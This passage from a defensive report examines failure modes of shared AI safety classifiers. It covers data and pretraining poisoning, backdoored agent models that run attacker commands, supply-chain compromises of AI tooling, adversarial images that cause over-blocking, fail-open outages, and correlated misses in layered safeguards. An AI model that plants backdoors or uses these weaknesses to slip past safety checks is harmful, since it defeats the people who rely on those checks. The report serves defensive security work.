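Operators can also defend against poison without recognising it, for example by limiting how many examples they accept from each account or customer. If the operator takes at most three attacks from an account, an attacker needs six accounts to supply 18. Accounts are easy to open at many companies, so a limit for each customer is stronger. With 900 collected attacks and a limit of 1% for each customer, the school's homework assistant could supply only nine, and the attacker would need a second customer to supply the rest.

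Another is to quarantine new examples until the operator has checked where they came from and whether other customers have reported the same attack. This delays the repair. In the earlier example of an operator that repairs its classifier in 5 days, a 5-day quarantine would double the expected harm, from 2,500 to 5,000. An operator could reduce this added harm by blocking the new attack with a narrow temporary rule while the examples are in quarantine.

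An operator can also avoid training on customers' traffic, as OpenAI says it does for its standalone moderation endpoint. The operator then has to get examples of new attacks elsewhere, such as from hired testers.

Before releasing a new version, an operator can test it on clean examples that never enter the training set. The operator needs to break down the results by subject and format, because an average can hide a narrow attack. Suppose 1% of harmless requests are legal questions, and a poisoned classifier blocks 98% of those and 1% of the other harmless requests. Its overall false positive rate rises only from 1% to about 2%, but in a separate test of 200 harmless legal questions, it would block about 196.

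Clean tests are much less useful against backdoors, because a test can reveal a backdoor only if it contains the feature the attacker chose, and only the attacker knows what that is. *Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026) points out that ordinary safety tests can expose a model that misbehaves generally, but some poisoned models misbehave only when a specific phrase appears. Operators therefore have to rely more on keeping bad examples out of the training set than on finding the backdoor afterwards.

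### The base model

Many classifiers start from the same few published language models, so a backdoor in one of those models could reach classifiers from several operators, even if they have never shared data.

This requires the backdoor to survive the operator's own training. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this with models that run commands on a computer. They trained models of three sizes from scratch, with 0.1% of the pretraining text poisoned, then trained each one for several more rounds on clean data. They counted an attack as successful if the model ran the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts.

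With the more effective of two triggers, the success rate was 13.1% for the 0.6-billion-parameter model, 51.9% for the 1.7-billion model and 92.7% for the 4-billion model. The other trigger reached only 10.5% even in the largest model. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on tests of general ability, so an operator comparing base models would have had no reason to avoid them.

Hu and colleagues pretrained on 100 billion tokens, so a poisoning rate of 0.1% means 100 million poisoned tokens, more than most people could plant unnoticed. At the lowest rate they tried, 0.0005% or 500,000 tokens, the attack still sometimes worked on the largest model.

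These models wrote commands. Training a model as a classifier might remove more of what the base model had learned, because it teaches one narrow task, or it could leave the backdoor in place. Hu and colleagues' results are a reason to test whether the backdoor would survive, but they do not show that it would.

Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) argue in *Malice in Agentland* that one compromised base model could spread a backdoor to thousands of deployments. They base the number on how concentrated the AI industry is, not on measurement. In their experiments, four existing guardrail models and an existing method that examines a model's weights all failed to detect or prevent the backdoors they planted in AI agents.

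An operator's best protection is to know how the developer trained the base model and on what data, though developers seldom publish this in full. A cryptographic signature on the weights shows that no one has altered the file since the developer released it, but it gives no protection if the developer unknowingly trained on poisoned text.

### The release channel

An attacker who controls the operator's publishing system can replace the classifier or the software around it without influencing any training. With a hosted service, the change reaches every customer at once, but with installed software, the damage depends on how many customers install the bad version before someone removes it.

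Two incidents in 2026 show how such a compromise unfolds. LiteLLM is a gateway between companies' applications and many language models. On 24 March, an attacker published two malicious versions of it on PyPI, the public site from which programmers install Python software. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), these versions appeared to contain code that collected passwords and access keys and sent them to a site outside LiteLLM's control.

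LiteLLM says the versions were available for about 40 minutes. NHS Digital's *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise* gives times almost three hours apart, 10:39 and 13:38 UTC. LiteLLM warns that anyone who installed the software up to 16:00 may be affected.

LiteLLM's maintainers believe the attack began with Trivy, a security scanner they used to check their own software. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces the same campaign to a compromise of Trivy five days earlier. The failure of a shared safety tool thus reached LiteLLM's maintainers and then their users.

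The second incident involved Guardrails AI, a framework for building AI applications. An attacker published a malicious version on 11 May, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-45758*, an entry in the US government's database of software flaws. Security researchers found it within about two hours, and PyPI quarantined the project. The code stole credentials and used them to spread to other packages, according to OSV's *MAL-2026-3607* (2026), an entry in a public list of malicious packages. Gurucul, a security company, reports that the project said the attacker had stolen an employee's access token.

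According to NVD, the maintainers found no evidence that user data left through their own systems. This is only partly reassuring, since stolen data could have gone straight from users' computers to the attacker.

In both cases the attacker wanted credentials, and none of these accounts describes a change to a safety verdict. But someone who can publish a version that steals passwords could also publish one that skips the safety check. That version might take longer to find because, unlike code that contacts an unfamiliar website, a filter that blocks slightly less than it should may leave no trace in network logs.

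Customers who had pinned their software to an exact version were safe. LiteLLM's official ready-made image, which specifies the version of each component, did not include the malicious releases, and neither did its hosted service. Customers who automatically installed the newest version during those hours got the malicious one. Pinning can also delay fixes, because the customer has to decide when to install them. Customers of a hosted classifier can pin a version only if the operator offers numbered versions, which Jigsaw did not do for Perspective.

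LiteLLM now signs its images so that customers can check who made them. Signing stops an attacker who has a stolen password but not the signing key, but it doesn't stop one who gets inside the process that builds and signs the software. SLSA (2026), a project that sets standards for recording how software was built, describes such an attack on TanStack, a set of tools for web developers. The attacker published 84 malicious packages, all with valid records that named the correct project and build process.

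Operators therefore need controls on the build process as well as signatures. After the attack, LiteLLM isolated its build environments and separated its release system from the rest. An operator could also require two people to approve each new version of a classifier, so that one stolen token is not enough to release one. It could release updates in stages, so that a bad one reaches few customers at first.

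## What happens when the classifier blocks harmless requests or stops answering?

A shared classifier can also fail by blocking harmless content or by not answering. Every customer is then affected at once, and those with no other filter must either turn users away or run without a check. Poisoned training data can cause over-blocking, and Anthropic's repair of Fable 5 caused a milder form of it. Attackers can also trigger false positives without tampering with the classifier, and operators can cause them by accident.

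### Harmless pictures that a classifier blocks

Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested an attack on guard models, here meaning classifiers that read an image together with its accompanying text, in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, an August conference paper. The attacker alters a harmless photograph so slightly that people don't notice, but the classifier judges it unsafe. The attacker then posts it on public websites. When an unsuspecting user downloads the picture and asks an AI product to edit or describe it, the classifier blocks the request.

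The attacker never has to contact the product but does need the classifier's weights, so the attack mainly threatens open-weight classifiers. Shi and colleagues suggest that a competitor might use it to drive users away.

They attacked four open classifiers by altering harmless photographs from two public collections. They tested each altered photograph with ten requests that a real user might make, none of which they had used to design the alteration. The classifier under attack blocked 75.6% to 85.9% of these requests, compared with at most 0.4% with the unaltered photographs. The other three classifiers blocked only 0.7% to 3.7%.

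Shi and colleagues attribute the gap to the classifiers' different vision encoders, the components that turn an image into numbers. Although they did not test this explanation separately, it fits the low transfer between LLaVA-Guard and Qwen-Guard, which come from the same research project but build on different models.

Using different classifiers would therefore have contained this attack. Suppose users send 1,000 requests with pictures altered to fool Llama Guard 3 Vision, spread evenly over 100 deployments. If all the deployments use that classifier, it blocks about 828 of the requests. If they are split equally among five classifiers with different encoders, Llama Guard 3 Vision blocks about 166 and the other four together block at most about 30. To disrupt the rest, the attacker would have to make new pictures for each classifier. An attacker who is a competitor might not want to, because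 pictures that rarely fool other classifiers are also unlikely to disrupt the competitor's own filter.

The attacker can also choose which violation the classifier reports. In about 80% of cases, Llama Guard 3 Vision placed a harmless picture in the category the attacker had picked, such as violent crime. This could hurt users of any product that suspends accounts after serious violations.

Simple image processing helped only a little. Compressing the pictures lowered the attack's success rate from 78.4% to 71.2%, and smoothing them lowered it to 61.4%. But Shi and colleagues did not attack a hosted service, and their attacks transferred poorly between classifiers, which suggests that an attacker without the right weights would usually fail.

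### Faulty updates

Operators have caused larger failures by mistake. On the morning of 31 January 2009, Google's search engine marked almost every result with the warning "This site may harm your computer". Google's malware warnings, part of its Safe Browsing system, rely on a list of dangerous web addresses. *Google mistakenly warns that search results ‘may harm your computer’* (Gaither, 2009) quotes the company's explanation that someone had entered a single slash in the list, and the slash matched every web address.

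Computerworld's *Human error caused Google search bug* makes clear that the mistake was Google's, although Google's first statement seemed to blame StopBadware, a non-profit that helped it identify dangerous sites. According to Dark Reading's *Google typo causes malware warning misfire*, the warning page sent so many confused users to StopBadware's website that the site went offline.

Google had released the list in stages, but this did not help much, because a staged release can contain a fault only if someone finds it before the last stage begins. According to the company's timings, reprinted in The Next Web's *Google Broke Because of Human Error!?* (2009), the errors began between 6:27 and 6:40 am Pacific time and ended between 7:10 and 7:25. The faulty list took 13 minutes to reach everyone, and the first users got the repair 43 minutes after the first errors.

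CrowdStrike, which sells security software for companies' computers, caused a much more damaging failure on 19 July 2024, when it sent out an update to detect new attack techniques. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the update used 21 pieces of information, but the software supplied only 20. When the software tried to read the missing one, Windows crashed. Earlier updates of the same type had worked because none had used the 21st piece, and the company's tests had not used it either.

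Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the CrowdStrike update affected 8.5 million Windows devices. These were less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many ran critical services. A shared component's market share can therefore understate the damage it could do.

CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). This protected computers that had not yet received it, but not those that had already crashed, so Microsoft had to publish instructions for repairing them by hand. Ten days later, about 99% of the usual number of Windows machines running the software were back online.

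A hosted classifier is more like Google's list, because the operator can restore the old verdicts for everyone at once. An update that crashes customers' own servers could take as long to recover from as CrowdStrike's.

CrowdStrike already released its main software in stages, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. The 19 July update went through a separate channel for responding quickly to new threats, and that channel had neither protection. Classifier operators may be tempted to skip the same protections when they need to fix a bypass quickly.

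### Timeouts, rate limits and outages

A classifier can fail to answer for three common reasons:

- **Timeout.** The customer's server stops waiting after a set time. A short limit turns a slow classifier into a failed one, and a long limit keeps users waiting.
- **Rate limit.** The operator rejects requests above a quota, to protect its machines or share them fairly.
- **Outage.** The service returns errors or cannot be reached.

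OpenAI's moderation service has had several such failures. OpenAI's *Elevated error rates for omni-moderation-latest between 18:50 UTC and 20:20 UTC* (2025) records 90 minutes of errors in June 2025. OpenAI's *Elevated errors for Moderation API* (2025) records a partial outage that November that lasted about 36 hours. Pingoru's *Elevated error rates and latency for Moderation API* (2026), a copy of another OpenAI notice, describes errors and delays on 23 April 2026 that lasted a little over an hour and eased when OpenAI added capacity. The notices do not include the share of requests that failed, so the 36-hour outage may have seriously disrupted some customers and barely affected others.

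An upgrade can also disrupt service for customers who have not switched to the new model. In the forum thread *Content Moderation API throwing Internal Server Errors*, developers complained of server errors and unexpected rate limits after OpenAI released its multimodal moderation model. One of them also hit limits on the older text model.

Customers of a shared classifier may all need it most at the same time. OODA Loop reports that Jigsaw's engineers sometimes saw sudden rises in requests to Perspective. A major news event, for example, could fill many newspapers' comment sections at once. Customers can also make an outage worse by repeating failed requests. If every server tries each request three times, the operator faces triple the normal traffic while it is trying to recover. Waiting longer before each new attempt reduces this load.

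### Failing open or failing closed

Suppose a classifier stops answering for 30 minutes, during which one deployment receives 10,000 requests, 0.1% of them harmful. If the deployment fails open, 10 harmful requests reach the main model unchecked. If it fails closed, it refuses 9,990 harmless ones. Failing closed is better only if letting one harmful request through is more than 999 times as bad as refusing a harmless one.

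Even a working classifier makes mistakes, so these figures slightly overstate the outage's effect. At the 0.5 threshold in the earlier example, the classifier would have missed 1 or 2 of the 10 harmful requests and blocked about 100 of the harmless ones. The main model and the attackers matter more than these mistakes do, as the table shows.

| Situation | Harmful answers if the deployment fails open | Harmless requests refused if it fails closed | Failing closed is better if one harmful answer is worse than |
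|---|---|---|---|
| The main model answers everything | 10 | 9,990 | 999 refusals |
| The main model refuses half of the harmful requests | 5 | 9,990 | 1,998 refusals |
| The main model answers everything, and attackers send ten times as many harmful requests | 100 | 9,990 | 100 refusals |

The last row matters because attackers have a reason to be more active during an outage. If a deployment fails open, requests that the classifier would normally block get through, which saves attackers the work of finding a bypass. Even a deployment with its own classifier, which was not worth attacking in the earlier example, can then become a target.

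Sharing a classifier also makes deployments fail together. If 100 deployments with this much traffic rely on the same classifier, the same half-hour outage either leaves 1,000 harmful requests unchecked or causes 999,000 harmless ones to be refused. Separate classifiers might be down for just as long over a year, but usually not all at once.

### What real integrations do by default

Several software libraries that add safety checks to AI products fail open by default. OpenAI says that if a check cannot run, its Guardrails library reports that nothing was wrong and lets the request continue. OpenAI calls this default "Fail-Safe Mode", which could mislead developers because engineers often use "fail-safe" for the opposite, as when a railway signal turns red if it loses power. The stricter "Fail-Secure Mode" raises an error if a check cannot run.

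Mend's *Error handling* describes the same default for another library, including when a network error occurs during the check. The library still marks the result as a failed check, so a developer who looks for the mark can stop the request.

A third library, AgentSea, asks a language model whether content is safe or should be blocked. Its code in *lib/agent_sea/guardrail/llm_guard.ex* lets content through if the model's provider returns an error, although a setting can change this. It also lets content through if the model's reply is neither of the two expected answers, and no setting can change that.

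Other documentation gives customers less guidance. LiteLLM's *OpenAI Moderation* explains how its gateway blocks a request that breaks the policy and warns about rate limits and network problems, but gives no rule for what to do when the check itself fails. Microsoft's *Azure Open AI content filtering* advises developers to check that the filter's result contains no error. This suggests that an answer can arrive without a completed check, and that a customer who ignores the error would fail open without deciding to.

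These examples may not be typical of the industry, and companies may change the defaults before they launch a product. Failing open is an understandable choice for library maintainers, because developers quickly notice a product that refuses everyone, while unchecked requests may cause no visible problem. For the same reason, a company may not discover how its product fails until an outage. It can find out earlier by disconnecting the classifier in a test system and sending a few requests.

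### When the service ends for good

An operator can also shut down a classifier permanently. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the last day of Perspective. Jigsaw stopped considering requests for higher quotas after February 2026, so customers whose traffic has grown since then may reach their limits before the service ends. It offers customers no direct help moving to another tool. Jigsaw says it is closing Perspective because AI has advanced and there is less demand for a separate tool of this kind.

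Small customers may have few alternatives. In *Discourse Google Perspective API*, a thread about a Perspective plugin for Discourse forums, one user wrote that they had no other tool for toxic comments and that Gemini Flash 2.0, a general language model, was not good enough for their community. Others recommended a newer version of Gemini and Discourse's own AI features. Discourse's staff said they had been contacting customers, but another user learned of the closure only while switching the plugin off.

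The closure also affects the research that Hartmann and colleagues counted, which used Perspective to evaluate language models. After December, researchers will not be able to score a new model's text with Perspective, so they won't be able to compare it directly with those older results.

Perspective's customers have a date to plan for, but a bankruptcy, legal order or contract dispute could end a service with much less warning. Fable 5's users, for example, lost access to the model within hours of the government's directive.

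### A local fallback and a rule for each action

A customer can prepare for an outage by keeping a second classifier on its own machines. Even a fairly poor one can be much better than allowing or blocking every request. The table shows what happens to the same 10,000 requests if the fallback misses 40% of harmful requests and blocks 5% of harmless ones.

| Response to the outage | Harmful requests let through | Harmless requests refused |
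|---|---|---|
| Fail open | 10 | 0 |
| Fail closed | 0 | 9,990 |
| Use the local fallback | 4 | About 500 |

Open-weight classifiers make a fallback affordable for more companies, though someone still has to pay for the hardware and maintain it. In *OpenAI's new safety tools are designed to make AI models harder to jailbreak*, Nolan (2025) warns that the downloadable tools may give users a false sense of security. A fallback could do the same if a company installs it and never measures how many harmful requests it misses. The company could check whether the fallback still works, and how much worse it is than the main classifier, by sending it a small share of normal traffic and comparing the two classifiers' verdicts.

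The fallback also needs to be separate from whatever has failed. A local copy of the main classifier keeps working during an outage at the operator, but it makes the same mistakes on altered pictures. A second hosted service can fail together with the first if both run in the same cloud. It may also be overloaded if hundreds of customers switch to it in the same minute, as StopBadware's website was by Google's users.

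Customers can apply different failure rules to different actions. By default, the security company Arcjet's direct check of a user's text fails open, so the text goes through if the check cannot run. Its checks on tool calls, in which an AI agent uses another program to do something, block the action if they cannot run. The tool never starts in that case, according to Arcjet's *OpenAI Agents agent guard*. This division makes sense if the main danger is that the agent sends money or deletes files, but less so if a text answer could itself be dangerous.

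A customer could also divide requests by subject. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 requests concern chemistry, medicine or computer security, and these include 8 of the 10 harmful ones. If the deployment fails closed only for those subjects, it refuses 492 harmless requests and lets 2 harmful ones through unchecked. It needs to recognise the subjects without the classifier, for example by using a word list or separate sections of the product.

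Some actions can wait until the classifier is working again. A newspaper can hold a comment, and an agent can save an email as a draft. If a product fails open, the customer can keep the unchecked requests and send them to the classifier after the outage. This is too late to stop a harmful answer, but it shows which accounts took advantage of the outage. It also requires storing private text for longer.

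### Delayed releases and tested migration

After the 2024 crash, CrowdStrike began releasing its rapid updates in stages too. A new update goes first to a small test group, then to larger and larger ones. The company waits at each stage to check for problems and withdraws the update if it finds any. CrowdStrike says this should limit failures such as sudden increases in false positives, as well as crashes. Customers can now also choose when and where to install these updates.

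The length of each stage matters as much as the number of stages. If Google had sent its faulty list to 1% of users and waited an hour, it would probably have found the mistake before it reached the other 99%. An operator may need days to repair a bypass, so even an urgent repair could go through an hour-long first stage without adding much delay. But subtler faults, such as a classifier blocking slightly more medical questions than before, could take days to notice.

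Customers of hosted classifiers often cannot delay an update themselves. According to an answer in the Microsoft forum thread *Updates to content filtering*, Microsoft can change the classifiers behind Azure's filters without changing the service version, and it publishes no list of these changes. Since February 2025, customers have been able to choose a filter configuration for each request, which lets them try new settings on part of their traffic but does not let them keep an old classifier.

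Customers can still watch for changes, for example by sending the same 200 harmless requests to the classifier every hour and raising an alarm if it suddenly blocks many of them. When a customer complained in May 2026 that Azure was rejecting safe requests, a Microsoft moderator replied in *Azure OpenAI content filter 400 errors blocking* (2026) that the errors came from the built-in content filter. Regular tests would help customers tell whether the classifier or their own traffic had changed.

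Moving to a new classifier requires a more careful comparison, because a score of 0.7 from one classifier may mean something different from a 0.7 from another. The customer can run both on the same traffic for a few weeks while only the old one blocks anything. Suppose the old classifier blocks 200 of 10,000 comments, and the customer sets the new one's threshold so that it would also block 200. If only 120 comments appear in both groups, the new classifier would let through 80 that the old one blocked and block 80 that the old one let through. Someone should read those 160 comments before the switch, even though the totals match. Perspective's customers can make this comparison on live traffic only until the end of December.

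## Do extra layers of defence fail independently?

A customer can put another safeguard behind a shared classifier, so that a harmful request gets through only if both miss it. People usually argue for this approach, called defence in depth, by multiplying the layers' miss rates. If each layer misses 10% of harmful requests and they fail independently, 1% get past both (0.1 × 0.1). If the layers tend to miss the same requests, more than 1% get through.

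### The formula for two layers

Let *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> be the two layers' miss rates, and let *ρ* be the correlation between their misses. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact rate at which both layers miss the same request:

joint miss rate = *p*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>2</sub> + *ρ* × √(*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) × *p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>))

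When each layer misses 10%, the square root is 0.09. A correlation of 0.5 then adds 0.045 to the 0.01 from multiplying the two miss rates, for a joint miss rate of 5.5%.

| Correlation between misses | Joint miss rate | Of every 100 requests one layer misses, the other stops |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90 |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 72 |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45 |
| 1 | 10% | 0 |

At a correlation of 0.5, the extra layer still stops nearly half of the harmful requests that the other layer misses. But a customer who relied on multiplying the two layers' miss rates would let through more than five times as many harmful requests as it expected.

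The correlation between two layers' misses can be misleading when their miss rates differ, because it can reach 1 only if the rates are equal. If one layer misses 5% and the other 20%, the highest possible correlation is about 0.46. That sounds moderate, but at that value the weaker layer misses everything the better one misses, so it adds no protection. The joint miss rate is easier to interpret.

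### Why separately built systems fail together

Two systems can have correlated failures even if they share no code, data or staff. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) proved this for critical computer programs in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. Engineers sometimes had several teams write separate versions of such a program so that the versions could check one another.

They imagined a large population of programmers who all write a program for the same task. For each input *x*, *θ*(*x*) is the share of these programs that fail on it, so it measures how difficult the input is. If someone picks two programs at random, the chance that both fail on *x* is *θ*(*x*)². The joint failure rate is the average of this over all inputs, and the average of a square always equals the square of the average plus the variance:

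joint failure rate = (mean of *θ*)² + variance of *θ*

Multiplying the programs' failure probabilities gives only the square of the mean difficulty. The probability that they fail together is higher by exactly the variance of difficulty, which is zero only if every input is equally difficult. That is unlikely for any real task.

The same reasoning applies to safety classifiers. Suppose 90% of harmful requests are easy and a typical classifier misses 2% of them, while the other 10% are hard and it misses 82% of them. The average miss rate is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.82 = 10%. Two separately built classifiers both miss 0.9 × 0.02² + 0.1 × 0.82², or about 6.8%, of harmful requests. If their misses were independent, both would miss only 1%. The variance in miss rate between easy and hard requests adds the other 5.8 percentage points, and the correlation between the two classifiers' misses is 0.64.

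Further layers help little here. Three classifiers together miss 5.5%, compared with 0.1% if they failed independently. Even ten together miss about 1.4%, a higher rate than two independent classifiers would have.

Eckhardt and Lee mainly analysed programs that vote, where the system fails if most of them are wrong. But if any layer of safeguards can block a request, the stack fails only when every layer misses it. The formula for the probability that two systems both fail is the same in either case.

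Their model also assumes that inputs arrive at random in fixed proportions, but an attacker can choose to send only hard requests. In the example, each classifier would then miss 82% of the requests and both would miss 67%. Since 0.82² is about 67%, the two classifiers would be failing independently on these requests, but together they would still stop only a third of them because each is weak on its own.

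Two layers can also miss fewer requests than they would if they failed independently, provided each is strong where the other is weak. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, extends the formula to two systems for which different cases are difficult. The excess is then the covariance between their difficulties, which can be negative. Suppose the customer adds a specialised classifier that misses 11% of the easy requests but only 1% of the hard ones. It also misses 10% overall, but the pair misses 0.28%, compared with the 1% given by multiplying their miss rates. Ghanem credits the earlier software reliability researchers Littlewood and Miller with showing that deliberately different methods can have this effect.

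### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption on real programs in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each write a program from the same specification. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with one another.

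Each program first had to pass 200 randomly generated tests. Knight and Leveson used a different set for each program, because a common set might have removed the same faults from all of them. They then ran every program on a million further tests between May and September 1984. For each test, they compared the program's 241 results with those of a reference program that had already been run on several million tests.

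Each program was very reliable on its own. Six never failed, and the other 21 were right on more than 99% of the tests. But programs failed on the same test much more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and on some tests eight failed together. Even if all 27 had failed independently on 1% of tests, a higher rate than any of them had, the chance of eight or more failing together at least once in a million tests would have been about 1 in 5,300.

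They concluded that the independence model "has to be rejected at the 99% confidence level" (quoted on the engineering writer Jack Ganssle's blog), but they limited this conclusion to the one problem they had studied. In a questionnaire, the students named surprisingly similar parts of the problem as the hardest, which supports Eckhardt and Lee's explanation.

No one was attacking these programs, and most of the students had little work experience, so the size of the effect may not carry over to safety classifiers. But the experiment shows that developing programs separately is not enough to make their failures independent. According to Ghanem, two research teams repeated it in 2026 with AI coding agents in place of students, and both found many shared failures.

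### Errors that language models share

Many newer safeguards are language models, which have much in common. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. Most of the data came from two public collections of answers to multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, the study counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

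| Collection | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often, but accuracy had a larger effect. On HELM, a shared developer raised agreement by about 2 percentage points. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13.5 points more often than two average ones, regardless of who developed them. A customer who buys the two best models from different companies may therefore get less variety than they expect.

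These figures show how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong (the joint miss rate). The distinction matters for safety classifiers because they usually choose between only two verdicts, so any two that both miss a harmful request must give the same wrong answer. Some of the agreement could also come from mistakes in the answer keys, because accurate models would agree on a correct answer that the key marks as wrong.

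### Seven safeguards around one model

Alotaibi and Ahmed, in August 2026, measured misses by safeguards directly. They tested seven safeguards for Vicuna-7B, an older open-weight chat model that is fairly easy to attack:

- a filter for improbable text
- a check for unusual tokens
- a safety classifier with 8 billion parameters
- two probes, which are small classifiers that read the chat model's internal signals
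- a standing instruction that encourages the chat model to refuse
- a method that answers several slightly altered copies of a request and goes with the majority.

Alotaibi and Ahmed used an automated attack to try to get harmful answers to 100 requests. They ran it three times against each safeguard, with the safeguard's identity available to the attack, then calculated how strongly the failures of each pair of safeguards were correlated across the requests.

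Among the 15 pairs of safeguards that did not include the safety classifier, none detectably failed together more than repeated runs of the same attack did without any safeguard. The correlations for these pairs ranged from 0.49 to 0.65, which alone would strongly suggest a common weakness. But Alotaibi and Ahmed also ran the attack three times with no safeguard, and the successes of those runs had an average correlation of 0.62 with one another. Only five of the 15 pairs exceeded that average, by at most 0.026, and the three estimates behind it differed by up to 0.094.

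Most of the correlation came from differences between the requests. Vicuna answers some harmful requests readily and others hardly ever, regardless of the safeguard. When Alotaibi and Ahmed adjusted for how often each request had succeeded without a safeguard, the average correlation among the 15 pairs fell from 0.585 to 0.171.

The safeguards still did not fail independently, and a customer who multiplied their miss rates would be badly wrong about how often they all miss. The control runs show only that the experiment gives no evidence that the way any two safeguards work makes them fail together.

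The six pairs that included the safety classifier had correlations of 0.01 to 0.11. The attack succeeded on 3% of attempts against the classifier, compared with 74% without a safeguard, so the classifier had few failures that another safeguard could share. The classifier did worse against a different automated attack, which made about a thirtieth as many attempts but got past it 19% of the time.

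Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated the experiment with Llama-2-7b-chat, which refuses more often. Without a safeguard, the attack succeeded on only about 15 of 100 requests, and the correlations between control runs ranged from 0.17 to 0.50, too unstable for a useful comparison. Correlations are therefore hardest to measure for strong defences, which customers most want.

### The same wording and the assembled stack

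The attack generated new wordings for each safeguard, so these correlations show whether two safeguards are vulnerable to the same kinds of request, not whether one message gets past both. In a real deployment, every layer receives the same message, so Alotaibi and Ahmed also sent 800 of the attack's finished messages to all seven safeguards.

The safety classifier blocked 786 of the 800 messages, but the filter for improbable text and one of the probes blocked none. The filter and the probe therefore had a correlation of 1.000 with each other and with the unprotected model. Without the comparison to the unprotected model, someone could have mistaken two safeguards that blocked nothing for two that worked but missed the same messages.

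Alotaibi and Ahmed then attacked the safeguards together as one stack. They compared the result with a prediction based on the separate tests. The prediction counted a request as getting through only if it had got past every safeguard individually.

| Stack | Predicted harmful answers per 100 | Actual harmful answers per 100 | Strongest safeguard alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven safeguards | 2 | 2 | 3 |
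| Six, without the safety classifier | 47 | 57 | 65 |

Adding five weaker safeguards to the strongest of the six prevented about 7 harmful answers per 100, compared with the 17 expected from testing each one separately. None of the four pairs that Alotaibi and Ahmed assembled did better than its stronger member alone.

The separate tests also underestimated the effect on ordinary users. They predicted that the seven safeguards together would leave 60 of 100 harmless requests unanswered, compared with 8 for the chat model alone, but the true number was 83. Of those, 23 were refused only when the safeguards were combined. Some of the safeguards change the chat model's instructions or the text it receives, and together these changes caused the extra refusals. Two classifiers that only allow or block text would not interact in this way.

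Attackers can also design an attack against a whole pipeline from the start. Alotaibi and Ahmed cite work by McKenzie and colleagues (2026) in which such attacks defeated layered safeguards.

### Rules and language models as gates

More promising results come from safeguards that work in very different ways. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, October 2026) tested gates that check an AI agent's proposed actions, such as deleting a database, before the agent carries them out. One gate was a set of 174 rules that search for dangerous patterns in an action's text. The other four were language models, three versions of Claude and one OpenAI model. The gates judged 1,119 actions, 560 of which they should have blocked.

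| Pair of gates | Missed by each alone | Expected joint misses if independent | Actual joint misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and a Claude model | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 of 560) |
| Two Claude models | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 of 560) |

Yang converts such results into a number of "multiplication-equivalent layers", which is how many independent layers, each with the stack's typical miss rate, would produce the actual joint miss rate. The number is ln *P* / ln *g*, where *P* is the joint miss rate and *g* is the geometric mean of the separate miss rates. For the two Claude models it is ln 0.052 / ln 0.105, or about 1.3, so running both gives a customer the protection of about 1.3 independent layers. Complete overlap in misses gives 1 if the miss rates are equal and somewhat more if they differ.

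Each pair of language models was worth between 1.2 and 1.6 independent layers, while the rules paired with any one language model were worth between 1.8 and 2.1. All four language models together were worth fewer than two independent layers. Choosing a model from another developer made little difference. A DeepSeek model scored between 1.3 and 1.4 when paired with each of the other four.

A gate's accuracy on its own was also a poor predictor of how much it added to the other gates. Extra rules for cloud services cut the rule set's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, counting a referral to a human as a miss, but they caught no dangerous actions that any three of the language models had all missed. A crude list of 50 patterns missed 86% of the dangerous actions but caught a few that three language models had all missed.

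Yang's test actions come from the project that produced the rules, and its developers had tuned the rules on some of them. The rules missed 46 of 87 dangerous actions in a set about cloud services and software building, which they were not written for. On another team's collection of risky commands, every gate missed most cases, and the failures of pairs that included the rules were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence.

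The tests detected no correlation between the failures of the rules and those of the language models, but the data were too sparse to rule one out, and Yang does not claim to have shown independence. For the rules and the OpenAI model, the results were consistent with odds of a joint miss anywhere from a third to ten times those expected under independence. No one tried to defeat the gates, and Yang warns that the results offer no assurance against an attacker who looks for actions that both kinds of gate miss.

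### Why the cause is hard to identify

Layers can miss the same request because it is hard for any safeguard or because the layers share something, such as training data or a base model. A customer who replaces one layer with a less similar one may remove a shared weakness, but the change will help less with requests that are hard for any safeguard. A raw correlation between misses does not distinguish shared weaknesses from hard requests. In the earlier example with easy and hard requests, the classifiers had nothing in common, yet their misses had a correlation of 0.64.

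Researchers try to separate the causes by comparing cases of equal difficulty, but they can't observe difficulty directly. For each pair of language models, Yang estimated an action's difficulty from how many of the other gates missed it. Difficulty explained 54% of the excess joint misses when the estimate used the other two language models, but only 32% when it also used the rules. Counting referrals to a human as misses raised these figures to 62% and 48%, although the gates' verdicts were the same in all four calculations.

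Suppose all four language models miss an action that the rules catch. The action may be difficult to judge, or the models may have learned the same blind spot from similar training data. A measure of difficulty based only on language models rates the action as difficult in both cases, whereas one that includes the rules rates it as easier. The data don't show which measure is right, so Yang calls the share due to difficulty "not identifiable" and warns against treating the remainder as proof of a shared mechanism.

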